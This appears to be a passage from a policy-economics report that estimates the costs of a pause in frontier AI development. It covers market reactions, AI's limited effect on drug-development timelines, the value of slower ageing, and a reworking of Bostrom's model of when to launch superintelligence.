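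Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained the split in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). If AI progress slows, the hyperscalers can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already have, while the chipmakers lose their customers' spending. This contradicts McCluskey's model, in which hyperscalers lose a third of their value, though investors may have been picturing a gentler slowdown than the one he modelled.

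A one-day price reaction depends on both the size of a possible loss and how much the news changes its probability. If investors believe that a pause would cut prices by 27.8%, and news raises its probability by one percentage point, prices should fall by about 0.28%. Taken at face value, the 0.48% fall would mean that Amodei's essay raised the probability of McCluskey's pause by about 1.7 points. The falls in the chip funds would imply a rise of eight or nine points, and the gains at Alphabet and Meta would imply that the probability fell. No single change in probability fits all three, so either investors expected a different kind of slowdown or other news moved prices.

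The fall coincided with oil rising above $105 a barrel, the yield on ten-year government bonds touching 5%, and traders expecting the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Luria also doubted that the laboratories would slow down, since none had announced a halt to training. The fall didn't last. Within a week, enthusiasm for Meta's AI assistant had drawn investors back to AI shares, according to *KI-Euphorie bekommt Dämpfer* (Stephan and Kurschat, 2026).

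OpenAI's pause in late September was a real halt, though only at one company. On Monday 28 September the Korean memory-chip makers SK hynix and Samsung closed down 4.6% and 4.8%, according to *Aktien von SK hynix und Samsung unter Druck*. This time Meta's shares also fell, about 3% before the New York market opened. But finanzen.at's *Tech-Aktien unter Druck* (2026) noted that investors were also reacting to tension in the Middle East and to a report that China might let its companies buy certain Nvidia chips.

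Ordinary business news moved the same shares just as much. On 8 October a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than the company had previously indicated sent the main chip index down 3.4%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Ends Lower As Report Of Weaker-Than-Expected OpenAI Revenue Drags Chipmakers*. Even after that day's losses, the S&P 500 was still 1.9% above its 14 September close.

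A much larger fall came in November, when the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in a single week, and a leading chip fund fell to 42% below its summer peak, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the sell-off to a leadership crisis at Nvidia, the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections and worries about circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers. American manufacturing stayed near a four-year high, but a few weeks is too short for lower share prices to affect spending much.

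The 42% fall happened without a pause, and it is not far short of the 56% that McCluskey expects chipmakers to lose in an enforced one. If AI shares fall that far again before 2028 and stay down, a pause would destroy much less market value.

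## Medicine and science postponed

If a pause delays a treatment, some patients may die before it arrives, and that loss is permanent in a way that shareholders' losses may not be. Supporters of AI made this argument in September 2026, after Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) replied in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that AI had so far produced more excitement about new medicines than evidence.

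A pause delays a medicine only if a better model would have brought it to patients sooner. Developing a drug takes many steps, and several of them involve waiting for something no model can speed up.

### From a better model to a treated patient

A new drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years to develop (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Researchers first look for a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease, and then design a molecule that acts on it. A company tests the molecule on people in three phases. If the results are good, a regulator reviews them, factories make the drug and doctors prescribe it.

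| Step | Usual time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a drug | 3–5 years | Knowledge of the disease, laboratory tests |
| Phase 1 trial (20–100 people) | Several months | Checking safety and dose |
| Phase 2 trial (up to several hundred patients) | Several months to 2 years | Seeing whether the drug works |
| Phase 3 trial (300–3,000 patients) | 1–4 years | Recruiting patients and following their illness |
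| Approval | 8–12 months | Regulators' review |
| Manufacture | Months to years | Factory capacity |
| Uptake | Years to decades | Doctors' habits and health budgets |

The trial times come from the FDA, the American drug regulator, and are collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The steps before approval often take longer than the table shows, because the search for a target can last decades and companies pause between phases to raise money.

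AI has clearly shortened the design step. Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, used it to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks the target. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took roughly 18 months, against the three to five years that *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives as typical. Insilico measured its own speed, so the figure deserves some caution. The company chose its drug candidate in early 2021, and the first Phase 3 patient took it more than five years later, on 9 September 2026 (IntuitionLabs, 2026). Even at face value, AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years of a process that will probably take about ten.

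Finding the right target is harder. Daphne Koller, an AI researcher who founded the drug company insitro, thinks the industry has become good at making molecules but often aims them at the wrong biology (Shaywitz, 2026, *AI in Drug R&D*). About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets.

General-purpose AI may help here. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that Stanford University researchers organised 37,000 AI agents into a "virtual biotech", which catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week. The agents found that drugs were 48% more likely to reach the market if they aimed at genes that are active mainly in one type of cell and behave like an on-off switch. They also proposed a lung cancer treatment using only information from before January 2025, and by August 2025 a drug company had independently arrived at the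 same broad idea. The Stanford team sees this as validation, but it also means that patients in this case would have waited no longer without the agents.

The pace of a clinical trial depends mostly on the disease. AI can help find patients, choose hospitals and draft documents, but, as Shaywitz points out, it can't make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster so that doctors can learn whether a drug slowed it. AI could still save time by predicting which trials will fail. Companies spend about $140 billion a year on trials, and regulators approve only around 12% of drug candidates, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. A Danish start-up, BioinvestGPT, simulated six large trials before their results were known and correctly predicted five. Coin tosses would get at least five right about 11% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

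AI has made little measurable difference to the steps after clinical trials. The FDA aims to decide within about a year of receiving an ordinary application, or about eight months for a priority drug. It gave its reviewers an AI assistant in June 2025. That month it also announced a programme to review some drugs in one or two months, but the programme relies mainly on senior staff reviewing each drug as a group. Manufacturing can also be the slowest step. American patients faced shortages of the weight-loss drug semaglutide from 2022 until early 2025 because its maker, Novo Nordisk, couldn't produce enough.

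Uptake can take longer than all the steps before it. GSK finished the main trial of RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, in 2014. The World Health Organization then asked for pilot programmes. In January 2024, Cameroon became the first country to add the vaccine to routine childhood immunisation outside those pilots.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Results have been mixed, as five trials show.

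| Drug and disease | Trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Phase 3, 1,108 patients | About 70% had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11–13% on placebo |
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Phase 3, 606 patients | More than 35% had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on a rival drug |
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Phase 2a, 71 patients | Lung capacity rose by 98 ml at the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo |
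| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase 2, 62 patients | Lesions shrank in 50% on the high dose and 28% on placebo, but the company later dropped the drug |
| BEN-2293, eczema | Phase 2a, 91 patients | Safe, but failed to reduce itching and inflammation as hoped |

Zasocitinib has the strongest results. Pharmacally's *Takeda’s Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results* (2026) and ChemXplore's *Takeda's zasocitinib outperforms deucravacitinib in Phase 3 psoriasis head-to-head* report them in more detail. The FDA will probably decide in early 2027 whether to approve it. But people in the industry disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, since its discoverers at Nimbus Therapeutics combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

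The rentosertib trial was much smaller, with 71 patients divided into four groups, so only about 18 took the highest dose. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 186 ml for their gain in lung capacity, and −116 to 76 ml for the change in the placebo group. From these we can estimate a difference of about 119 ml between the groups, with a 95% interval of roughly −11 to 248 ml. The drug may well work, but a trial this small can't rule out that it has no effect. Insilico's Phase 3 trial is due to treat about 320 patients for a year.

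*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) found that 80% to 90% of such drugs succeeded in Phase 1, well above the industry average. In Phase 2, where companies first learn whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, which is close to average. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer figure of 45% for companies built around AI, against 29% for the industry. But the samples are small. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs, presented to a cancer conference in 2026, that found only eight had completed Phase 2. If four of eight drugs succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

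Rentosertib and zasocitinib are weak evidence about frontier development, though supporters of AI sometimes cite them as a reason not to pause. Scientists designed both drugs with specialised software before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A pause on training the most capable general models would not have delayed either drug, unless the rules also restricted the much smaller systems that drug companies use.

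### When a delayed model delays a drug

Suppose that researchers could find a certain drug with existing AI, but a better model would shorten the design step by six months. If a pause holds back the better model for a year, they can carry on with the old one and finish six months late. The delay to the drug is therefore

the smaller of the length of the pause and the time the better model would have saved.

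A year-long pause means patients get a drug a full year later if it could not be found without the better model. The pause does not delay treatment if hospitals are already running as many trials as they can, because drugs designed sooner would only wait longer for a trial.

Better models could matter more by raising the success rate. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review that Andreas Bender led and Shaywitz co-wrote, compares equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole process. Shaywitz explains that improving the odds of success in trials, especially around Phase 2, has the largest effect. If AI raised the industry's Phase 2 success rate from 29% to 45% and nothing else changed, about 55% more drugs would reach patients from the same number of trials. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so delaying that improvement by a year would postpone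 or lose nearly 30 drugs.

No one has shown that a more capable general model would produce such a rise. The review calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited" and attributes this partly to developers working where data are plentiful, mostly on finding molecules that bind to a target. Databases already list more than a million such molecules, but only thousands of drugs are on the market.

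### Fifty years of biology in five

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guessed that powerful AI would compress the biological progress of the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct experiments as well as analyse data.

Amodei thinks that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, with about one major new tool or technique a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounting for more than half of it. The same few scientists often make these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarcer than data or equipment. Scientists also often make them years later than they could have. They had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend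 on each other, so many clever researchers could work on them at once. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, but doubts that it could make them a hundred times as fast, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

Amodei also argues that many trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Small benefits do require much larger trials. If 10% of patients die with the standard treatment, researchers need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts the death rate to 9%, but about 430 if the drug cuts it to 5%. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough.

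However, a smaller trial isn't always much shorter. If patients would otherwise die over five years, researchers still have to wait a good part of that time to see whether a treatment keeps them alive. The Covid vaccine trials were unusually quick because the virus was spreading so fast. Pfizer counted 170 cases among about 43,000 volunteers in less than four months. Moderna had designed its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, without any powerful AI, and the eleven months from then to authorisation went mostly on testing and manufacture.

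The second objection, from Koller, is that scientists have measured too little of human biology for even a very clever system to deduce the cures. Amodei anticipates this, arguing that AI would design the experiments and invent better instruments, not just study old results. They disagree about whether more intelligence can speed up measurement in living people, and past improvements give some reason for doubt. Jack Scannell, a co-author of Bender's review, says in Decoding Bio's *A conversation with Jack Scannell* that DNA sequencing and computational drug design have become enormously more efficient. Yet in 2012 he and his colleagues found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950.

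Two years after the essay, the question is still open. Amodei's forecast period starts only when powerful AI exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026, so slow progress in 2025 and 2026 doesn't refute his forecast. It does show how hard the later steps are to speed up. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company set up to develop medicines using the protein-structure system AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had hoped to start human trials by the end of 2025 and then moved the date to the end of 2026.

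Amodei thinks cancer deaths, now about 10 million a year, could fall by 95% or more. If he is right, then by the rule we used for economic growth, a one-year delay would lead to about 9.5 million more deaths in total, whether the fall took five years or fifty. In the no-takeoff case, AI might speed up the fall in cancer death rates from the current 2% a year (Amodei's figure) to 2.2%. Delaying that by a year would lead to about 20,000 more deaths annually for as long as the lag lasted.

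### How researchers have counted the deaths from past delays

Most estimates of past delays multiply the number of deaths a treatment would have prevented each year by the years of delay. The hard part is knowing what would have happened without the delay.

In 1985 Dale Gieringer compared the dates on which drugs reached the United States and other countries. He estimated that slow FDA approval led to the loss of between 21,000 and 120,000 American lives a decade, while strict rules saved at most 10,000 by keeping dangerous drugs out. Such estimates can be wrong in ways that even this sixfold range doesn't reflect. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a beta blocker for heart patients, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s, after it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings.

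Other beta blockers did save lives after heart attacks, but doctors were slow to prescribe them. The FDA approved the first for that purpose in 1981, yet in the mid-1990s only about half of the older Americans who were ideal candidates left the hospital with a prescription. An estimate that assumed every eligible patient got the drug from the day of approval would have been at least double the true figure.

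The economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues studied the opposite change, a speedup in drug approval. After 1992 the FDA charged drug companies fees, hired more reviewers and made decisions faster. The economists estimated in a 2008 paper that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if the faster reviews caused all the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew, they estimated the loss at 56,000 years at most.

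South Africa is the most convincing example. In the early 2000s its government resisted giving antiretroviral drugs to people with HIV. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of patients treated with the number the country could feasibly have reached, judging partly by what neighbouring Botswana and Namibia achieved. They estimated that more than 330,000 lives were lost from 2000 to 2005. The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead used the Western Cape, a province that had defied the national policy, as her comparison and estimated 343,000 lives lost between 1999 and 2007. The two estimates cover different periods but are close because the drugs already existed and other places were using them.

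Covid vaccines had no such comparison, because nearly every country was vaccinating at once. A team at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated 2.5 million over nearly four years. The teams made different assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus and died without a vaccine, and their estimates differ by a factor of about eight, even though Covid vaccines are among the most closely studied medical interventions.

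A pause on AI resembles the Covid case more than the South African one. If every leading country stopped, no neighbour would have a better model to compare against, and researchers would have to guess about drugs that nobody had invented. An estimate for AI also has to include the chance that the treatment never comes, which studies of past delays could leave out because they started from a treatment that works.

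### Lives lost to a one-year delay

We can still calculate the effect of a delay under different assumptions. About 62 million people die each year. If the advances that a pause delays would have cut deaths by 1%, a one-year delay would result in about 620,000 more deaths, roughly as many as malaria causes in a year. If they would have cut deaths by 10%, it would result in about 6.2 million more.

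A one-year pause could cause an effective delay shorter or longer than a year, so the table also shows delays of five months and 2.45 years. Five months is about what Gan's model gives for the most advanced AI after a 12-month pause, and 2.45 years is the expected delay if a one-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting 30 years.

| Fall in yearly deaths | Five-month delay | One-year delay | 2.45-year delay |
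|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 260,000 lives | 620,000 lives | 1.5 million lives |
| 10% | 2.6 million lives | 6.2 million lives | 15 million lives |

A 1% cut in deaths is plausible in the no-takeoff case if better models improve the odds of success in clinical trials, though the benefit might take decades to appear. A 10% cut would need something like the safe-takeoff case, since it is equivalent to preventing more than half of all cancer deaths. If existing AI could achieve half of the reduction in deaths, the losses from a pause would be half as large.

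Each life in the table is one that a treatment would have extended. If the average patient would have gained ten years, 620,000 deaths amount to 6.2 million lost years of life. The total could be much higher for a childhood vaccine and much lower for a cancer drug that adds a few months.

### What slower ageing would be worth

Most people now die of diseases that become common with age, including heart disease, cancer and dementia. A treatment that slowed ageing could therefore prevent more deaths than a cure for any single disease. In a 2021 paper, *The economic value of targeting aging*, the economists Andrew Scott and Martin Ellison and the geneticist David Sinclair estimated that slowing ageing enough to raise American life expectancy by one year would be worth $38 trillion, and that ten extra years would be worth $367 trillion.

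The method builds on the value of a statistical life. In the model, people value health and free time as well as income, and the parameters come from American data. Adding ten years of life by slowing ageing is worth nearly ten times as much as adding one, because the extra years are healthy. Healthy years are worth more than sick ones, and people who expect to live longer have more reason to want good health.

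The $38 trillion is the present value of the entire benefit, and a delay costs much less. At a 3% discount rate, delaying a steady benefit by one year loses about 3% of the total, or about $1.1 trillion for one extra year of life expectancy and $10.7 trillion for ten. The $10.7 trillion covers only the United States, but it is more than the $8.9 trillion of world output that a one-year delay to 10% growth costs in its first year.

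These figures depend on the treatment existing, working for everyone and reaching everyone. They leave out its cost and the chance that anyone will find it. Applying them outside the United States would mean deciding what poorer people would pay for a year of life. Sinclair has founded companies that work on ageing, so he has a financial interest in the subject, though the economic method is standard.

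Kuruc and Manley, in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, estimate a benefit of similar size using a different method. They suppose a treatment delays age-related decline by 20 years. For each year sooner that it arrives, they estimate a gain equal to more than 50% of annual income per person, plus more than 30% for the additional life itself. For the United States, that comes to about $24 trillion a year. Half of the income gain comes from having fewer dependents per worker. The other half depends on their more controversial view that a larger population makes everyone more productive. Both effects would take decades to build up, so the loss in the first years of a delay would be far smaller.

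The evidence that AI is close to such a treatment is thin. Insilico re-examined blood samples from its rentosertib trial with six "ageing clocks", AI models that estimate a person's biological age from proteins. Patients on the drug appeared 2.6 to 6.2 years younger than those on placebo, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging*. But the analysis covered only about 40 people, all with a serious lung disease, and scientists disagree about what the clocks measure. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the drug encouraging but said there had been no definitive trial, according to Business Standard's *An AI-generated lung medicine may also 'cure' ageing, trial shows*.

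### Discoveries that are hard to price

Mathematics needs no trials on patients, and a computer can often check a proof quickly. The model's ability is therefore much more likely to limit the pace of research, and a one-year pause could delay results by close to a year. Progress has been fast. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By late 2026, AI may also have solved the research problem about fluid flow mentioned earlier.

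Some of this work can be valued in money. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer programs. One of its programs schedules work in Google's data centres more efficiently, freeing about 0.7% of their computing power, which is worth several hundred million dollars a year at the company's 2025 rate of investment. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers in 48 steps, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Nobody knows what that result is worth, because it could lead to faster software or to nothing.

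Replacement cost also overstates the value of AI in biology, and on a larger scale. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Determining one shape in a laboratory costs roughly $100,000, so determining all of them would cost about $20 trillion, or two-thirds of a year's American output. No one would have paid that, and scientists will never look at most of those proteins. A better estimate would count the experiments that AlphaFold made unnecessary and the drugs that arrive sooner because of it, but those drugs are still in development.

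The cost of delaying a discovery depends on whether anyone is waiting to use it. Number theorists studied prime numbers for centuries before three computer scientists used them in 1977 to build the encryption that later protected online payments. A one-year delay to a theorem of 1850 would probably not have delayed those payments, but a one-year delay to the last missing piece in 1977 might have delayed the encryption by a year. Economists can't tell in advance which kind of discovery a pause would postpone. Acemoglu's forecast and GATE both put the value of this lost science at zero, which is almost certainly too low.

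## Deaths during the delay, counting only people alive today

So far we have treated a death during a pause as the loss of about ten years of life, because most people who die in a given year are old. Bostrom supposes instead that each of them could have lived another 1,400 years. His paper asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched, if they care only about the length and quality of their own lives. He didn't set out to estimate the loss from a false alarm, but we can do so by setting the danger to zero in his formula. The average living person then loses 33.6 years of life from a one-year delay. Other reasonable assumptions give ten years or eight weeks.

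### A risky operation

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated. About 170,000 people already die every day, so delay is dangerous too, and the question is whether building or delaying would give people alive today longer lives.

He makes four assumptions. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, medicine permanently gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If superintelligence goes badly, everyone dies at once. Only people who exist now count, which is the person-affecting view.

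In the simplest version, humanity launches superintelligence today or never. If the chance of catastrophe is *x*, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years and never launching gives 40. Launching is better when

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400,

or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% limit is calculated by giving a year of life in the 30th century the same weight as next year. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 32.6 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18.2, so the limit falls to 44%. We can rerun the comparison with two more of Bostrom's assumptions. One is that life after AI is twice as good as life now. The other is that extra years lose value as a person gets more of them, with a curvature of 0.26, his middle estimate from research on how people value their health.

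| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if AI gives 1,400 years | If AI gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 33% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% | 58% |
| The same, with curvature of 0.26 | 61% | 47% |

Even the lowest of these limits is above the 10% risk that worries many insiders. But all of them come from comparing launching now with never launching. Almost nobody proposes those as the only two options, and a pause is a choice about when to launch.

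### How long to wait

Bostrom writes the expected remaining life of the average person, if the launch happens *t* years from now, as

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m₀t*)) / *m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*)) / *m₁*.

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the years people can expect to live afterward if it does. The mortality hazard, or yearly chance of dying, is *m₀* = 1/40 before the launch and *m₁* = 1/1,400 after it. The chance of catastrophe is *p₀* today and shrinks at a rate *r* as safety research advances. If research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, *r* is 0.105.

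Waiting gives safety research more time, but people die in the meantime. The best moment to launch comes when the danger has fallen to

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

If the danger falls by a tenth each year, that level is 18.6%. Somebody who initially puts the danger at 20% should therefore wait about eight months, and somebody who puts it at 50% should wait more than nine years.

| Danger removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
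|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's published table gives 14.3 years in the top right-hand corner, but a reader pointed out that his formula gives 31.4.

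In the model, the best wait is longest when safety research is slow and the danger is high. If research makes no progress, waiting doesn't reduce the danger, so the best choice is to launch at once or, if the danger is close to certain, never to launch.

### The same formula with no danger

For a false alarm we set *p₀* to zero. A delay of *t* years then costs the average person

(1 − e^(−*m₀t*)) × (1/*m₁* − 1/*m₀*)

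years of life. The first factor is the chance of dying during the delay, and the second is the number of years AI would have added.

The chance of dying during a one-year delay is 1 − e^(−0.025), or 2.47%. If AI would have extended life from 40 years to 1,400, a gain of 1,360 years, the expected loss is 2.47% of that gain, or 33.6 years.

If AI would have added only 20 years, the loss is 2.47% × 20, or 0.49 years, which is about six months.

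To discount at 3%, Bostrom adds 0.03 to both mortality hazards. The remaining life of the average person is then worth 1/0.055 = 18.2 years without AI and 1/0.0307 = 32.6 years with it, a difference of 14.4 years. The first factor becomes 1 − e^(−0.055), or 5.35%. The loss is 5.35% × 14.4, or 0.77 discounted years.

| Delay | AI gives 1,400 years | AI gives 1,400 years, 3% discount rate | AI gives 60 years |
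|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 14 years | 0.33 years | 0.21 years |
| 1 year | 33.6 years | 0.77 years | 0.49 years |
| 10 years | 301 years | 6.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 30 years | 718 years | 11.6 years | 10.6 years |

If a one-year pause has a 5% chance of lasting 30 years, as in our earlier example, the expected loss in the first column doubles to about 68 years.

The first column is the least reliable because it depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400-year lifespan, which Bostrom says he chose "somewhat arbitrarily" as an illustration. If he had assumed that people would live for a billion years, the loss from a one-year delay would be about 25 million years per person. With a 3% discount rate, the same change raises the loss only from 0.77 years to 0.81. Anyone who quotes the 33.6 years should also say that it gives equal weight to a year of life in 3400 and a year of life now.

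All three columns describe the safe-takeoff case. In the no-takeoff case, we estimated that a one-year delay might lead to 620,000 more deaths, with about ten years of life lost per death. That averages less than seven hours per person across 8.2 billion people. For someone who gives a safe takeoff a one-in-ten chance, the expected figures are a tenth of those in the table, and the seven hours are small enough to ignore.

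### Two hundred million deaths in a year

About 62 million people die each year, as Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day also implies. A yearly death rate of 2.47% would instead mean about 200 million deaths in the first year among the 8.2 billion people alive today.

The error comes from giving everyone the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. This matches the average of 40 remaining years but puts the deaths too early. The world's population is fairly young, and most people alive today will die several decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short pause than the model predicts.

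The actual death rate is about 0.76% a year. Multiplying that by the 1,360 years AI would add gives a loss of about 10 years per person instead of 33.6. If AI would have added 20 years, the loss is 0.15 years, or about eight weeks. If AI would have given people 1,400 years, discounting future years at 3% makes the loss about 0.2 years.

The constant death rate overstates the harm of a false alarm, and it also makes the best pause for a real danger look too short. The best moment to launch depends on how many people are dying at that moment. With the actual death rate, someone who starts at a 20% risk and expects safety research to remove a tenth of it each year should wait about ten years, instead of the eight months implied by the constant rate. This holds even after allowing for today's population to grow older and die faster. The change is smaller with a 3% discount rate and the assumption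 that AI makes life twice as good. Someone who starts at a 50% risk should then wait about 11 years instead of 6.7.

The corrected loss from a one-year delay is about 0.7% of the 1,400 years that a safe launch would give, so the delay is worth making if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The 1,400-year figure barely affects this threshold, because a longer life raises the loss from dying during the pause and the loss from dying in a catastrophe by the same proportion. If AI would have added only 20 years, the threshold is about 0.25 percentage points.

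With the actual death rate, a one-year pause that reduced the risk from 10% to 9% would lengthen the average life of people alive today. With Bostrom's death rate, the same pause would shorten the average life, because it would have to reduce the risk by about 2.4 points to break even. Jones's model, in which AI halves mortality and brings faster growth, gave a threshold of 0.64%, but it also counts people who don't yet exist.

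### Better lives and longer lives

In the calculation so far, people who survive a delay lose nothing, since they get their 1,400 years a little later. If AI would also make life better, survivors lose something too, because they spend another year living as people do now.

The table gives the loss in years of life at today's quality, assuming 1,400 years of life after AI, a 3% discount rate and the actual death rate.

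| Quality of life after AI | Loss from a one-year delay | Fall in risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.2 years | 0.7 points |
| Twice as good | 1.4 years | 2.2 points |
| Ten times as good | 11 years | 3.4 points |

As life after AI gets better, the loss from delay keeps growing, but so does the loss if a catastrophe destroys that future. The threshold therefore never rises above about 3.7 points, which is roughly the discount rate plus the death rate. This is why Bostrom finds that the timing changes little whether life after AI is a thousand or ten thousand times better.

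People who discount the future are willing to wait longer for AI if it only lengthens life, because they care less about the distant extra years. If AI makes life much better, they want the improvement soon and are willing to wait less.

The curvature of utility makes people more cautious. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, which suggests that they value the second 40 years less than the first. A curvature of 0.26 reproduces this reluctance and lowers the threshold in the middle row from 2.2 points to about 1.6. Jones used much higher values, from 1 to 3, but for extra income rather than extra years.

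Bostrom's use of the curve has a weakness. He treats a catastrophe as a gamble that might leave everyone with a very short life, but he averages deaths during a delay into everyone's expected lifespan before applying the curve. Someone who dies during the pause therefore appears in the calculation as a slightly shorter life for everyone. If he applied the curve to each person separately, that early death would count for more, and the estimated loss from a mistaken pause would be larger than 1.6 points.

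### Old people and young people

The average loss is ten years, but about 62 million people would lose more than 1,300 years each, while everyone else would lose almost nothing. Most of the 62 million are old, so a person's expected loss depends heavily on age.

The next table uses rough American death rates and assumes that AI would have given everybody 1,400 years, without discounting.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Expected loss from a one-year delay |
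|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.3 years |
| 50 | 0.45% | 6 years |
| 80 | 5.5% | 76 years |

An 80-year-old loses nearly 60 times as much as a 20-year-old. The second column also shows roughly how much a one-year pause must lower the risk of catastrophe before a selfish person of each age should support it. That is more than a tenth of a percentage point for a 20-year-old and at least five and a half points for an 80-year-old.

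Bostrom draws the same contrast without these numbers. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He accepts that people's opinions may not follow their interests. For example, an old woman might want a long pause for her grandchildren's sake while they might want a short one for hers, but he thinks such concerns roughly cancel out.

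These differences make it hard to say how much "people alive today" would lose from a mistaken pause. If the officials who impose a one-year delay are mostly healthy and middle-aged, they each risk losing about six years of life, while the average 80-year-old risks losing 76.

### Priority for the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. If this view is right, a planner should give extra weight to the people who gain most from an early launch, and Bostrom argues that this would shorten the best waiting time.

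Bostrom says people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, so giving them priority makes a mistaken pause look worse. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in remaining years is much smaller because poor countries have younger populations.

It is harder to decide whether the old or the young are worse off. Counting the old as worse off because they have fewer years left makes a delay more harmful. Counting the young as worse off because they have lived fewer years makes it less harmful. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a disease that will kill them at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived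 less.

He prefers to count each person's total lifespan. In rich countries, people now around 80 have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most newborns will. Counting this way gives more weight to the old and raises the cost of delay. He isn't sure what it implies for poor countries, where many children die.

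The estimated cost falls most if we assume that about 70 years is a full life and that further years add little. By a rough count, slightly fewer than half of the 62 million people who die each year are under 70, and on average they die 27 years short of it. That is a loss of about 0.1 years per living person, a hundredth of the ten years we found above.

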